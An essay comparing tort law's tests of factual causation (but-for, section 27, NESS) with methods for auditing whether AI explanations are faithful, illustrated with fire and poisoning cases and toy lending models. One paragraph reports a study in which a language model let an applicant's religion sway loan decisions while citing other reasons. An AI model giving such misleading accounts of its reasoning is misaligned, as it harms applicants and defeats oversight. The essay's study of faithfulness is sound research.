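# Tort Law's Tests of Causation and the Faithfulness of AI Model Explanations

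## What is a faithful explanation, and what would an audit of one check?

Companies and public bodies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets credit, a job interview or a welfare payment. It is hard to tell why a model produced an output by inspecting the model, which may contain billions of numbers with no obvious meaning, so engineers have built methods that generate explanations of outputs. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reports how the model reached that particular output. In an explanation audit, someone other than the explanation's author checks whether it is faithful.

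Faithful explanations and audits of them both rest on causation. To explain a refusal by a low credit score is to claim that the score caused the refusal, and most tests of faithfulness work by removing something and seeing whether the output changes. Tort law, the branch of law that deals with civil wrongs such as negligence, has used a similar test for far longer. A claimant normally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a factual cause of the harm, meaning that it in fact brought the harm about. What the defendant should be liable for is a separate question. Lawyers have long known that the test gives the wrong answer when several causes were each enough to produce the harm. Few published works connect tort law's treatment of causation with research on faithfulness. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that researchers who study neural networks miss causes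 for the same reason, but it builds on the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis rather than on the courts.

### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each feature of the input by its importance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses the example of a fact-checking model that judges, from a passage of evidence, whether the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. An attribution would score each word of the claim and the evidence, and "Rodney", "California" and "USA" might score highest.

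A rationale is a set of input features given as the explanation, without numbers attached. For the same verdict, it might consist of the phrases "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County". Developers commonly make a rationale by taking the few features with the highest attributions, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

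A circuit is an explanation of what happens inside the network. It is a subgraph of the network's components that researchers claim carries out a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". Their circuit contains 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

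Language models can also explain their answers in prose, either afterward or in a chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. For example, a model acting as a loan officer may write that it is rejecting an applicant because their debts are too high relative to their income.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Written reasoning of that sort may not give the real basis for a decision, even when it appears to. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of loan applications that differed in one respect. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation, and Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, rejected one application and approved the other. Neither answer cited religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model described as an insurmountable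 concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. A single pair could be a fluke, but over 2,500 applications the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and it gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. This is good evidence that religion influenced the decisions as a group. But faithfulness concerns individual outputs, and an average effect of this size does not establish why the model approved or rejected a particular applicant.

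The usual terms for this gap come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledged that the terms were older, but many researchers were conflating them, and the paper argued for keeping them separate. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Language models already pose this risk. According to research that *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reviews, people often find a model's account of itself persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

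Nobody can measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because anyone able to tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against a yes-or-no standard. An explanation simpler than the model always loses something, so it is more useful to ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs.

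Researchers agree less on what an explanation should be accurate about. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges an explanation by whether reading it makes someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. This test is convenient, but an explanation could predict well and still misdescribe how the model reached the output at hand. Shanklin and colleagues think the general requirement is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims. A rationale, for example, can mean that the output depended on the chosen features, or that those features were enough to support it. These readings differ when an input contains two sufficient reasons, since each reason is enough to support the output, but the output depends on neither of them alone.

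### Who wants explanations audited

In the United States, a bank that declines a credit application has to give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, according to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). If the bank uses a complex model, it needs some assurance that the reasons its software selects are the ones on which the model acted. Shanklin and colleagues describe a further worry for regulators, that a lender could disclose an innocuous reason when it actually denied the application because of a protected characteristic. Someone who challenges a decision needs to know the real reason for it, and may have a legal right to some account of it, such as the right that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. A developer trying to fix a model's errors will change the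 wrong thing if the explanation points to the wrong feature. People outside the company need to check its explanations because, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) observe in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, the company controls both the model and the explanation method and may prefer a flattering answer.

How much an auditor can find out depends on access. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg considered an auditor who sees only a sample of cases, with the model's decision and explanation for each. In their framework, each explanation is a simple rule that should agree with the model throughout some region around the case. The auditor therefore has to find other cases inside the region and compare the rule with the model's decisions on them. When a model has many features, these regions are often so small that hardly any other case falls inside, and the auditor would need a prohibitive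 number of cases. Their proof covers only local explanations of this kind, and an explanation that passed the check could still mislead in other ways. Still, the result is a strong reason to let auditors examine the model itself.

### Ablation and the choice of baseline

An auditor with that access can use ablation, which means replacing an input feature or an internal activation with another value to see what changes. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a component of the network produces for a given input. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME, work by simulating the removal of features. They traced the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares cases that are alike in every respect but one.

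An auditor who removes an input usually has to replace it with something, because a loan model that expects a credit score usually cannot run on a blank. The replacement is called the baseline, and the result can depend on it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example from simulated credit records. A declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency, meaning a debt long overdue, and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the applicant's worse score. Compared with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average, credit use contributed most. Neither ranking is a mistake, because they answer different questions about the same applicant and model.

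Researchers have more options when they replace an activation inside a network. The simplest baseline is zero, but Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary and that later components may rely on the activation being near its usual level. They instead used averages over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name a head was passing on, but keeps the information that it was passing on a name. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relays the criticism that averages can push a model into states unlike any that normally occur. Another approach is to use an activation from a different real input. In Mueller's example, the researcher runs the model on "The managers", records the activation of one component, inserts it while the model processes "The manager", and checks whether the model's prediction shifts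 from "is" towards "are".

Researchers often leave these choices implicit, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out. Sometimes the choices make little difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits for six tasks by setting components to zero, then repeated the experiments with averages instead, and their conclusions held. But readers can tell whether the baseline matters only if the researchers have named it and tried another.

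### A network as a structural causal model

Ablation has a precise meaning because a neural network fits the definition of a structural causal model, and an ablation is an intervention on that model. Such a model is a set of variables. A few take their values from outside, and equations determine the rest from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and recomputing everything downstream. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes language models in these terms. The prompt supplies the outside values, the activations and the output are the other variables, and the network's computations are the equations.

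This puts the auditor of a model in a better position than a court. Nobody can rerun a road accident without the defendant, so a judge has to estimate what would have happened. With a network, McGrath and colleagues write, "we know the causal model with complete certainty", and a researcher can run any chain of interventions and read every variable. However, the researcher has complete knowledge only of the computation. Replacing an applicant's credit score shows what the model would have decided, but not whether the applicant would have repaid. The equations also connect enormous numbers of quantities without obvious meanings, so someone still has to choose which groups of them to treat as components.

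Even where every variable has a clear meaning, knowing all the equations does not settle which variable to call the cause.

### Two lending models

Imagine a lender that denies credit if the application has a fraud flag or the applicant fails a credit check. F = 1 means the application has a fraud flag, and S = 1 means the applicant has a low credit score. R = 1 means the credit check runs and the applicant fails it. D = 1 means the lender denies credit, so D = F or R.

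The lender could build this in two ways. In the PARALLEL model both checks always run, so R = S. In the CASCADE model the credit check runs only if there is no fraud flag, perhaps because credit reports cost money, so R = S and not F. Now an applicant has both a fraud flag and a low credit score.

| Variable | PARALLEL | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|
| F (fraud flag) | 1 | 1 |
| S (low credit score) | 1 | 1 |
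| R (credit check runs and fails) | 1 | 0 |
| D (denial) | 1 | 1 |

Both models deny this applicant, and they make the same decision for every other applicant too. Of the four possible combinations of F and S, each model approves only the one with neither a flag nor a low score. An auditor who saw only applications and decisions could therefore never tell the models apart, no matter how many cases the lender provided. The models differ in R, and only when an applicant has both a flag and a low score.

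An intervention reveals the difference between the two models. Suppose the auditor clears the fraud flag, setting F to 0 and leaving S at 1. In the PARALLEL model, R and D both stay at 1. In the CASCADE model, the credit check, which had not run before, now runs and fails, so R goes from 0 to 1 and D again stays at 1. The choice of baseline does not affect this result, because each fact is either present or absent and so has only one alternative.

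The lender still has to give the applicant a reason. It could cite the flag, the low score or both. It could also state the general rule that either one leads to denial. That rule would correctly predict every decision of both models, but it would not tell the applicant how the model reached this one. Which fact caused the denial, and is the answer the same for both models? Courts would begin with the but-for test, under which a fact is a cause if the denial would not have happened without it.

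## How do courts test for factual cause, and when does the but-for test fail?

Lawyers in negligence cases have often failed to separate factual cause from proximate cause, which concerns where liability should stop. Someone who delays a motorist for a minute may be a factual cause of the motorist's crash at the next junction, but no court would hold that person liable for it. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American torts casebook, calls the question of factual cause descriptive and the question of proximate cause normative.

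The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, summaries of American law that courts often adopt. Its first two Restatements of Torts used the single term "legal cause" for both factual and proximate cause. The third *Restatement of the Law, Torts* gave factual cause its own chapter and renamed proximate cause "scope of liability". Only factual cause matters for faithfulness. If a model explains a lending decision by citing a credit score, the explanation's faithfulness depends on whether the score affected the decision, not on whether it should have.

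### The but-for test at work

Courts usually decide factual cause with the but-for test, under which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. In *Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1969), an English court applied the test and found a negligent hospital not liable for a patient's death. Three night watchmen went to the emergency department after drinking tea and vomiting. The doctor on duty did not examine them, and told the nurse by telephone to send them home to their own doctors. Barnett, one of the men, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later. The judge found that the hospital had breached its duty, but that Barnett would have had little or no chance of getting the antidote in time even if the hospital had admitted him. He would have died even without the negligence, so the negligence did not cause his death.

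A but-for cause does not have to be the only cause. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a man weakened by several diseases and then poisoned. The poison is a but-for cause of his death if he would have lived without it, even though the diseases played a part.

To apply the but-for test, a court has to decide what would have taken the place of the defendant's conduct, much as an auditor has to choose a baseline for an ablation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), reprinted by CALI, a woman was prescribed 1,600 milligrams of a drug a day, twice the recommended maximum, and developed a fatal lung disease. Her husband had to show that the overdose, and not just the drug, had caused the disease. That meant comparing what happened with what would have happened on a proper dose, rather than without the drug. Negligence law uses careful conduct as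 its baseline, but an auditor has no such standard for deciding which credit score to substitute for an applicant's real one.

### When two fires merge

In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, sparks from a locomotive started a fire northeast of the plaintiff's property, while a fire of unknown origin burned to the northwest. The fires met 940 feet north of the property and then destroyed it. Justice Owen (1927), writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, found that either fire alone would have destroyed the property. The but-for test would therefore count neither fire as a cause, even though together they destroyed it.

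Lawyers call this duplicative causation, where two or more causes operate together and each is sufficient to produce the outcome. The railway's fire fails the but-for test, as the hospital's negligence did in *Barnett*, but the fire helped to burn the property down, while the hospital's negligence contributed nothing to the death. The test therefore gives the same negative result for conduct that contributed nothing as for one of several sufficient causes.

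The court held the railway liable for the whole loss. Owen reasoned that nobody could divide the damage between the fires, and that if each wrongdoer could plead the other's wrong as a defense, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss. These are good reasons of fairness to make the railway pay, but they do little to explain why its fire was a cause. Owen was also prepared to accept that the railway might owe nothing if lightning had started the other fire, since there would then be no second wrongdoer. Because a fire burns a house in the same way whatever started it, this exception makes sense only as a limit on liability.

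Seven years earlier, the Minnesota Supreme Court had ruled more broadly in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (1920). Jacob Anderson claimed that a locomotive had set fire to a bog near his land in August 1918, and that the fire smoldered until October 12, when it flared up and burned his property. Great fires swept through northeastern Minnesota that same day, and the railway blamed fires of unknown origin. The court held that if the railway's fire was a material element in the destruction, the railway was liable even if its fire had united with another "of no responsible origin". A state statute made railways liable for fires from their engines even without negligence, so the dispute was mainly about causation. Lawyers now cite *Anderson* as a standard case of merged fires, although Anderson himself argued that the bog fire had burned his property shortly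 before the great fire arrived.

### When one cause gets there first

If Anderson was right about that, the great fire destroyed none of his property, because it had already burned. This is preemption, in which one sufficient cause produces the outcome and stops another from operating. The usual illustration is a man who drinks a slow, lethal poison and is shot dead before it has any effect. Either act would have killed him without the other, so again neither passes the but-for test, but here the shot clearly caused the death and the poison did not.

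The law therefore counts a duplicative cause and leaves out a preempted one. Both fires in *Kingston* reached the property and burned it, whereas the shot stopped the man's heart before the poison had begun to do any damage. The poisoner has committed a serious crime but is not liable in tort for the death, because tort law compensates people for harm that a defendant did. Fairness also supports this result, since the victim's family can still sue the shooter. But fairness cannot be the whole explanation, because the poison would still not have caused the death if lightning had killed the man instead, and then the family would have no one to sue.

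CALI gives an easier case, in which a careless ambulance driver further injures the body of someone who has already died in a collision. The driver did not cause the death, because the driver's carelessness came after it. The poison case is harder because the poison came first. To identify the cause, one has to know which process ran to completion, not just the order in which people acted.

One way to save the but-for test is to describe the outcome more precisely. Without the shot, the man would still have died, but not at noon, so the shot was a but-for cause of his death at noon. This works when the two causes would have taken effect at noticeably different times. But it also counts too many things as causes, because anything that hastened or delayed the death by a second becomes a cause of the death at that exact moment. Describing the outcome as "death by shooting" assumes that the shot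 caused the death, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

### The courts' repairs

American courts' best-known response was to ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The phrase appeared in the instructions to the *Anderson* jury, which Casebriefs' *Anderson v. Minneapolis St.P. & S.St. M. R.R. Co* quotes at length. The judge told the jurors that if the bog fire had mingled with another fire, the railway was liable as long as its fire was "a material or substantial element" in the damage. If a greater fire had swept over the bog fire before it reached Anderson's land, they were again to ask whether the bog fire was a material or substantial factor. The first situation resembles duplicative causation and the second preemption, but the judge gave the jurors the same test for both and did not explain the difference.

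In *Peterson v. Fulton*, the Minnesota Supreme Court later connected this wording with a 1932 draft of the first Restatement, which made "substantial factor" the general test of cause. As a general test, it has serious problems. CALI observes that "substantial" has no fixed meaning. Some courts have also made the but-for test part of the substantial-factor test. In *Zuchowicz*, Connecticut law required the overdose to be a substantial factor in the disease, and to meet that requirement the claimant generally had to show that the overdose was a but-for cause. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health-law center at Harvard, the phrase has led people to confuse merged-fire cases with claims about toxic substances, where "substantial factor" concerns a claimant's exposure to the substance. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court abandoned the test as "unnecessarily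 confusing", even for multiple sufficient causes, but *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor* (Creedon and Gazda, 2021) notes that the decision did not change the test for toxic torts.

Massachusetts replaced the substantial-factor test with the approach of the third Restatement, whose text Open Casebook reprints. Section 26 is the but-for test. Section 27 covers cases with several acts, each of which would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time if the others had been absent, and it treats each act as a factual cause. In *Kingston*, for example, if there had been no northwest fire, the property would not have burned without the railway's fire, so the railway's fire counts as a cause. The same reasoning with the fires swapped shows that the northwest fire counts too. Massachusetts judges use the corresponding instruction only in "the rare case", according to the state's model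 instructions on *Premises Liability* (2024). Jurors in such cases need not make a but-for finding, according to a passage from *Doull* quoted in Legal Newsline's *Plaintiffs lawyers take on causation too confusing, Massachusetts Supreme Court rules*.

Sebok (2024) describes section 27 as firmly adopting the *Anderson* position, so the defendant's act is still a cause even when the second cause is innocent. Sebok explains in *Damages* that the Institute left the question of how much the defendant should then pay to a later section on remedies. This is tidier than *Kingston*, where a single ruling about "proximate cause" covered both issues.

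Section 27 is much clearer than "substantial factor", but it applies only to a particular kind of case and gives no general account of why each act "is regarded as" a cause. Read literally, it also requires each act to be enough to cause the harm by itself. Suppose three factories each release one unit of a pollutant into a river, and two units are enough to kill the fish. No single factory's release is necessary or sufficient to kill them. The wording of Section 27 does not cover cases like this, but the Institute's official commentary extends it to them.

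In *March v Stramare* (1991), a truck was parked along the center line of a six-lane road in Adelaide at about one in the morning, with its hazard lights on, while an employee unloaded fruit and vegetables. March, who was drunk and speeding, drove into the back of it. Australia's High Court held that the but-for test is a useful guide to causation but not the only test, and that judges should also rely on common sense and on value judgments about policy. Chief Justice Mason thought the test inadequate both where there is more than one sufficient cause and where a later act intervenes. Justice Deane added that the test can count too many things as causes, since having a head is a necessary condition of being decapitated but nobody would call it the cause.

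Justice McHugh agreed that March should succeed but objected to using common sense to decide what caused an injury. He argued that this would make judges' decisions less consistent, and that they should treat policy considerations openly as limits on liability. His objection is persuasive, especially as the case did not need a new test. March would not have hit the truck if it had not been there, and he would probably have seen it if he had been sober. The truck's presence and his drunkenness were both but-for causes, and the dispute was over whether his drunkenness should relieve the truck's owners of liability. Common sense would be an even worse guide for audits, because an auditor who follows it may approve the reason that looks most sensible, and so judge plausibility rather than faithfulness.

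### A court that held to but-for

In *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to relax the but-for test. Joshua Banka died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. A federal statute imposed at least 20 years in prison when death "results from" the use of a drug the defendant distributed. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. The government argued that contributing to a fatal mixture was enough, and pointed out that at least 46% of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug. The Court ruled that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation, as it had ruled for similar phrases in employment law. It reversed the part of Burrage's conviction that carried the 20-year minimum.

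Much of the opinion criticizes the alternatives as vague. The government said that its test excluded causes that were too insubstantial, but could not say how substantial a cause had to be. Would it be enough if the heroin had made death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%? This is a strong objection in a criminal case, where a defendant is entitled to know what the law forbids.

The Court's argument from ordinary language is weaker. If a baseball team wins 1–0 on a home run by its first batter, everyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, the Court observed, it would be surprising to read that the victory resulted from that early home run. But suppose the five runs came one at a time. Taking away any one of them still leaves the team ahead 4–2, so by the same reasoning the victory did not result from any of them. The but-for test's answer about the first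 run seems natural only when that run is considered alone.

*Burrage* does not reject the merged-fire cases, however. No expert had said that the heroin alone would have killed Banka, so the Court left open how to treat independently sufficient causes. It did refuse to adopt a leading treatise's rule for cases where several people's conduct together was a but-for cause of the harm, but the test would clear each of them individually. Under that rule, each person's conduct is a cause. No court had approved the rule by 1984. It would give the right result in *Kingston*, but read literally, it gives the wrong one for the poisoned man. He would have lived if nobody had poisoned or shot him, and the but-for test clears both culprits individually, so the rule makes the poison a cause of his death.

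### Not knowing who did it

Courts face a different problem when they do not know what happened. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), which CALI includes, two hunters negligently fired shotguns in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The pellet came from one of the two guns, but he could not prove which. The California Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could show that his shot did not cause the injury. Section 28(b) of the third Restatement similarly shifts the burden of proof to the defendants when the claimant sues everyone who exposed him to the risk and cannot reasonably be expected to prove which of them caused the harm.

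The problem in *Summers* was missing evidence, not the but-for test. If a perfect recording had shown that the pellet came from Tice's gun, the test would have identified his shot as the cause and ruled out the other hunter's. A recording of the fires in *Kingston* would not have helped, because the court already knew that both had reached the property and that either was enough to destroy it. *Summers* would also have been a case of duplicative causation if pellets from both hunters had struck the eye at the same moment and each had been enough to destroy it.

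In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after more than one employer negligently exposed them to asbestos. Medical science could not establish whose asbestos had caused the disease. Britain's House of Lords allowed the workers to recover damages from employers who had materially increased the risk. Like the rule in *Summers*, this is a rule of proof. It determines who loses when the evidence cannot identify the cause, but it does not change what it means for one thing to cause another.

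The two problems can occur together. Nobody knew who had started the northwest fire in *Kingston*, and Owen put the burden on the railway to show that it had a natural origin. That was a rule of proof, separate from the question of whether two sufficient fires can both be causes. *Burrage* also partly involved missing evidence, since the experts did not know whether Banka would have survived without the heroin.

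### Applying the tests to the lending models

An auditor with full access to a model has little need for rules of proof but can still face an overdetermined outcome, such as the denial of the applicant who had both a fraud flag and a low credit score. PARALLEL always runs the credit check, while CASCADE skips it when there is a fraud flag. To apply the but-for test, the auditor changes one fact about the applicant and recomputes R (the credit check runs and fails) and D (denial).

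| Facts about the applicant | PARALLEL | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|
| Flag and low score (actual case) | R = 1, D = 1 | R = 0, D = 1 |
| Low score only | R = 1, D = 1 | R = 1, D = 1 |
| Flag only | R = 0, D = 1 | R = 0, D = 1 |
| Neither | R = 0, D = 0 | R = 0, D = 0 |

Removing either the flag or the low score alone leaves the denial in place in both models, so neither fact passes the but-for test. An auditor who trusted the test would have to conclude that nothing in the application caused the denial.

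The cases about fires and gunshots suggest a better answer, although applying them to software is an analogy, not settled law. PARALLEL resembles *Kingston* because both checks ran and each result was enough for a denial, so the flag and the low score were both causes. CASCADE resembles the shooting of the poisoned man because the flag led to the denial and kept the credit check from running, which makes the low score a preempted cause. If a lender using CASCADE told this applicant "we denied you because of your credit score," the explanation would be unfaithful, even though the score would have been enough for a denial had the check run.

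Section 27 gives the right answer in PARALLEL. Without the flag, the denial would have depended on the low score, and with a high score, it would have depended on the flag, so both count as causes. But the same is true in CASCADE, where section 27 can exclude the low score only through its requirement that each act would have caused the harm "at the same time". If the credit check takes a day, the denial would have come later without the flag, so the low score does not count. If the check is instantaneous, the low score counts as a cause even though the check never ran. The answer should depend on whether the applicant failed a check that actually ran, not on how fast the check is, and neither section 26 nor section 27 tests for that. Legal scholars developed the NESS test, which looks for a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome, partly to deal with cases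 like these.

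## What does the NESS test add, and how does it fare against its critics?

Richard Wright, an American law professor, set out the NESS test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under the test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Wright and Puppe, in *Causation* (2016), trace the idea to the nineteenth-century philosophers Arthur Schopenhauer and John Stuart Mill, who observed that an effect follows from a whole set of conditions, each necessary for the set to be sufficient. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré brought the idea into law in *Causation in the Law* (1959), with a test that West, in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, calls largely identical to Wright's.

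In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a closely related idea, the INUS condition, short for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Mackie's example is a short circuit that starts a house fire. The short circuit was insufficient because the fire also needed other conditions, such as something flammable nearby, but it was necessary to the set because those conditions would not have burned the house without it. The whole set was sufficient but unnecessary, because the house could have caught fire in some other way. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, point out that Wright's test is broader because it allows the sufficient set to be necessary as well and includes causes of overdetermined outcomes, which Mackie's account excluded.

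### Two fires and three factories

To apply the test to the merged fires in *Kingston*, one first lists conditions that existed when the house burned. The railway's fire and the northwest fire had both reached the property, the buildings were flammable, and nobody was able to put the flames out. Next, one looks for a set of these conditions that included the railway's fire and was sufficient for the destruction. The railway's fire, the flammable buildings and the lack of firefighters make up such a set. The other two conditions alone would not have destroyed the house, so the railway's fire was necessary to the set and counts as a cause. The northwest fire is also a cause, because it is necessary to a second set in which it replaces the railway's fire.

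The but-for test removes the railway's fire from the world but leaves the northwest fire burning. The NESS test removes the railway's fire only from a chosen set of sufficient conditions that already excludes the northwest fire, so it avoids having to imagine that the northwest fire did not exist, which section 27 of the third Restatement requires. When an outcome has only one sufficient set, the two tests agree, so Wright and Puppe describe the but-for test as a corollary of the NESS test that works only without overdetermination.

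NESS also covers the three polluting factories, which the wording of section 27 leaves out. Any two releases form a set sufficient to kill the fish, and neither is sufficient alone, so all three factories are causes. Pisano, Prakken and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling Cause-in-Fact in Legal Cases through Defeasible Argumentation*, give *Fairchild* the same structure, in which asbestos from any two of three employers was enough to cause the cancer. On those facts, NESS makes every employer a cause. But the main difficulty in *Fairchild* was missing medical evidence. NESS could not have helped the House of Lords with that, because identifying a sufficient set requires already knowing what is sufficient to cause the cancer.

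### What does "sufficient" mean?

The NESS test is imprecise about what makes a set of conditions sufficient. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, raised this problem with Wright's version of the poisoning and shooting, in which Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned and Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem to form a sufficient set, and the set would not be sufficient without the poison, so the poisoning seems to pass the test even though the shot killed her. Wright answered that the set must also include Victoria's being alive when the poison took effect, which she was not. Halpern replied that the first two conditions are sufficient without this one, because Victoria either dies from the poison or is already dead when it would take effect.

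Fumerton and Kress make the same objection with a case in which a collapsed bridge blocks a river and stops a ship from reaching port on time. A second bridge has also collapsed further upriver, and it would have stopped the ship if the first had not. Wright held that the second collapse was not a cause, because the ship never got that far. But the second bridge was down and the ship was below it, and these facts, together with the laws of nature, entail that the ship would not arrive. The second collapse is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set.

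Fumerton and Kress trace the problem to two meanings of "sufficient". A set of conditions is lawfully sufficient for an outcome if the outcome follows from the set and the laws of nature. This is too weak for a test of causation. We can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not make the pole that tall. Wright needs causal sufficiency, which means that the conditions actually bring the outcome about. But Fumerton and Kress argue that the test then comes close to defining causation in terms of itself.

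Wright accepted the distinction and in 2011 published a fuller account of causal sufficiency, quoted in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020). A causal law links a set of conditions to an immediate result and runs in only one direction, so the pole's height can explain the shadow but not the reverse. A set is causally sufficient only when every condition in such a law is met. Most causes work through a series of these laws, and each law in the series has to apply in fact. This completed-process requirement means that every step between the cause and the outcome must have occurred. Poison kills by disrupting a living body, and that never happened to Victoria. A fallen bridge delays a ship by blocking its way, and no ship came to the second bridge.

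This handles preemption, but it does not answer the charge of circularity. Someone who had no idea what causation was could not learn it from a definition that relies on causal laws. But courts and auditors can draw on causal knowledge they already have. A pathologist knows how the poison works and can say whether the process had begun. The problem is even smaller for an auditor with access to a model, since the equations of a structural causal model already specify which variables determine which. Beckers argues that these equations can serve as Wright's causal laws, although Wright is skeptical of such formal accounts. The objection is more serious for NESS as an analysis of what causation is than as a test for people who already know how the process works.

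### Chance and too many causes

Fumerton and Kress also object that NESS assumes a deterministic world. Suppose someone plants a bomb that goes off when a radioactive atom decays, and it destroys a house five minutes later. The decay was a matter of chance, so no set of earlier conditions was sufficient for the explosion, and planting the bomb fails the NESS test, though it passes the but-for test. But if a neighbor had planted an ordinary bomb timed to explode ten minutes later, the first bomb would fail both tests, even though it destroyed the house. This gap matters little for software. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, but an auditor can record the random numbers and include them among the conditions.

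The NESS test also counts a great many conditions as causes. If a switchman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide, the sufficient set must include the fact that nobody else stepped in. Fumerton and Kress note that Bill Gates's failure to monitor the switchman is then as much a NESS condition as the switchman's own failure. They do not regard this as a serious defect. Wright's test is meant to identify causes, not the people who should pay, and a court considers only conditions that involve wrongdoing. An auditor can similarly narrow the search by testing only the reasons a model's explanation gives and those it may have left out.

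A related complaint is that the NESS test counts trivial contributions as fully as large ones. But it is easy to misjudge which contributions are trivial. Suppose a lender denies anyone with 10 or more risk points, and an applicant has 9 for missed payments, 9 for high debt and 1 for a recent change of address. The change of address passes the NESS test because it brings the missed payments to 10, and the missed payments alone are not enough for a denial. Despite its single point, it matters to the decision in exactly the same way as the debt, because any two of the three items are enough for a denial and no single item is.

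The complaint is fairer when someone throws a lit match into a forest fire that then burns down a house. If the fire can be divided into parts, some part of it was just too small to burn the house without the match, so the match counts as a cause. NESS gives only a yes or a no, so it cannot show that the match hardly mattered. This is a drawback for judging explanations, because an explanation that gave the match as the main reason would mislead people even though the match passed the test.

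### Stapleton's and Moore's alternatives

The legal scholar Jane Stapleton preferred to repair the but-for test. Her "targeted but-for" test sets aside other factors that were also enough for the harm, then asks whether the conduct would have made the difference. For the fires in *Kingston*, this is the same reasoning as in section 27. Judges and jurors already know how to ask a but-for question, which makes the test more practical than talk of sufficient sets. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, criticized the proposal and defended NESS. Preemption is a problem for both tests. If one sets Sharon's shot aside, Victoria would have lived without the poison, so the targeted test needs a rule about which factors one may set aside. The natural rule would again depend on which process was completed.

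Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, rejects the NESS approach entirely. NESS explains a single case of causation through general laws, whereas Moore takes causation to be a relation between particular events that does not reduce to laws or to what would otherwise have happened. On this view, Sharon's shot caused the death because of what passed between the two events, and no one needs to compare sets of conditions. Moore also holds that causation comes in degrees, which would let him say that the match contributed almost nothing to the forest fire. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, objects that Moore relies too much on intuition, especially his own. An auditor applying Moore's account would also have to rely on intuition, because even if Moore is right about what causation is, his account gives no procedure that two auditors could follow and expect to reach the same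 answer.

### NESS in the courts

Scholars have accepted NESS more readily than judges have. West, writing in the early 2010s, found no American court that expressly used it and general indifference in Scotland. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do once they hear of it, though he is hardly a neutral observer. His work has also had an indirect influence, according to Pisano, Prakken and Sartor (2026), who credit it in *From Cause-in-Fact to Legally Relevant Cause through Argumentation* with inspiring the third Restatement.

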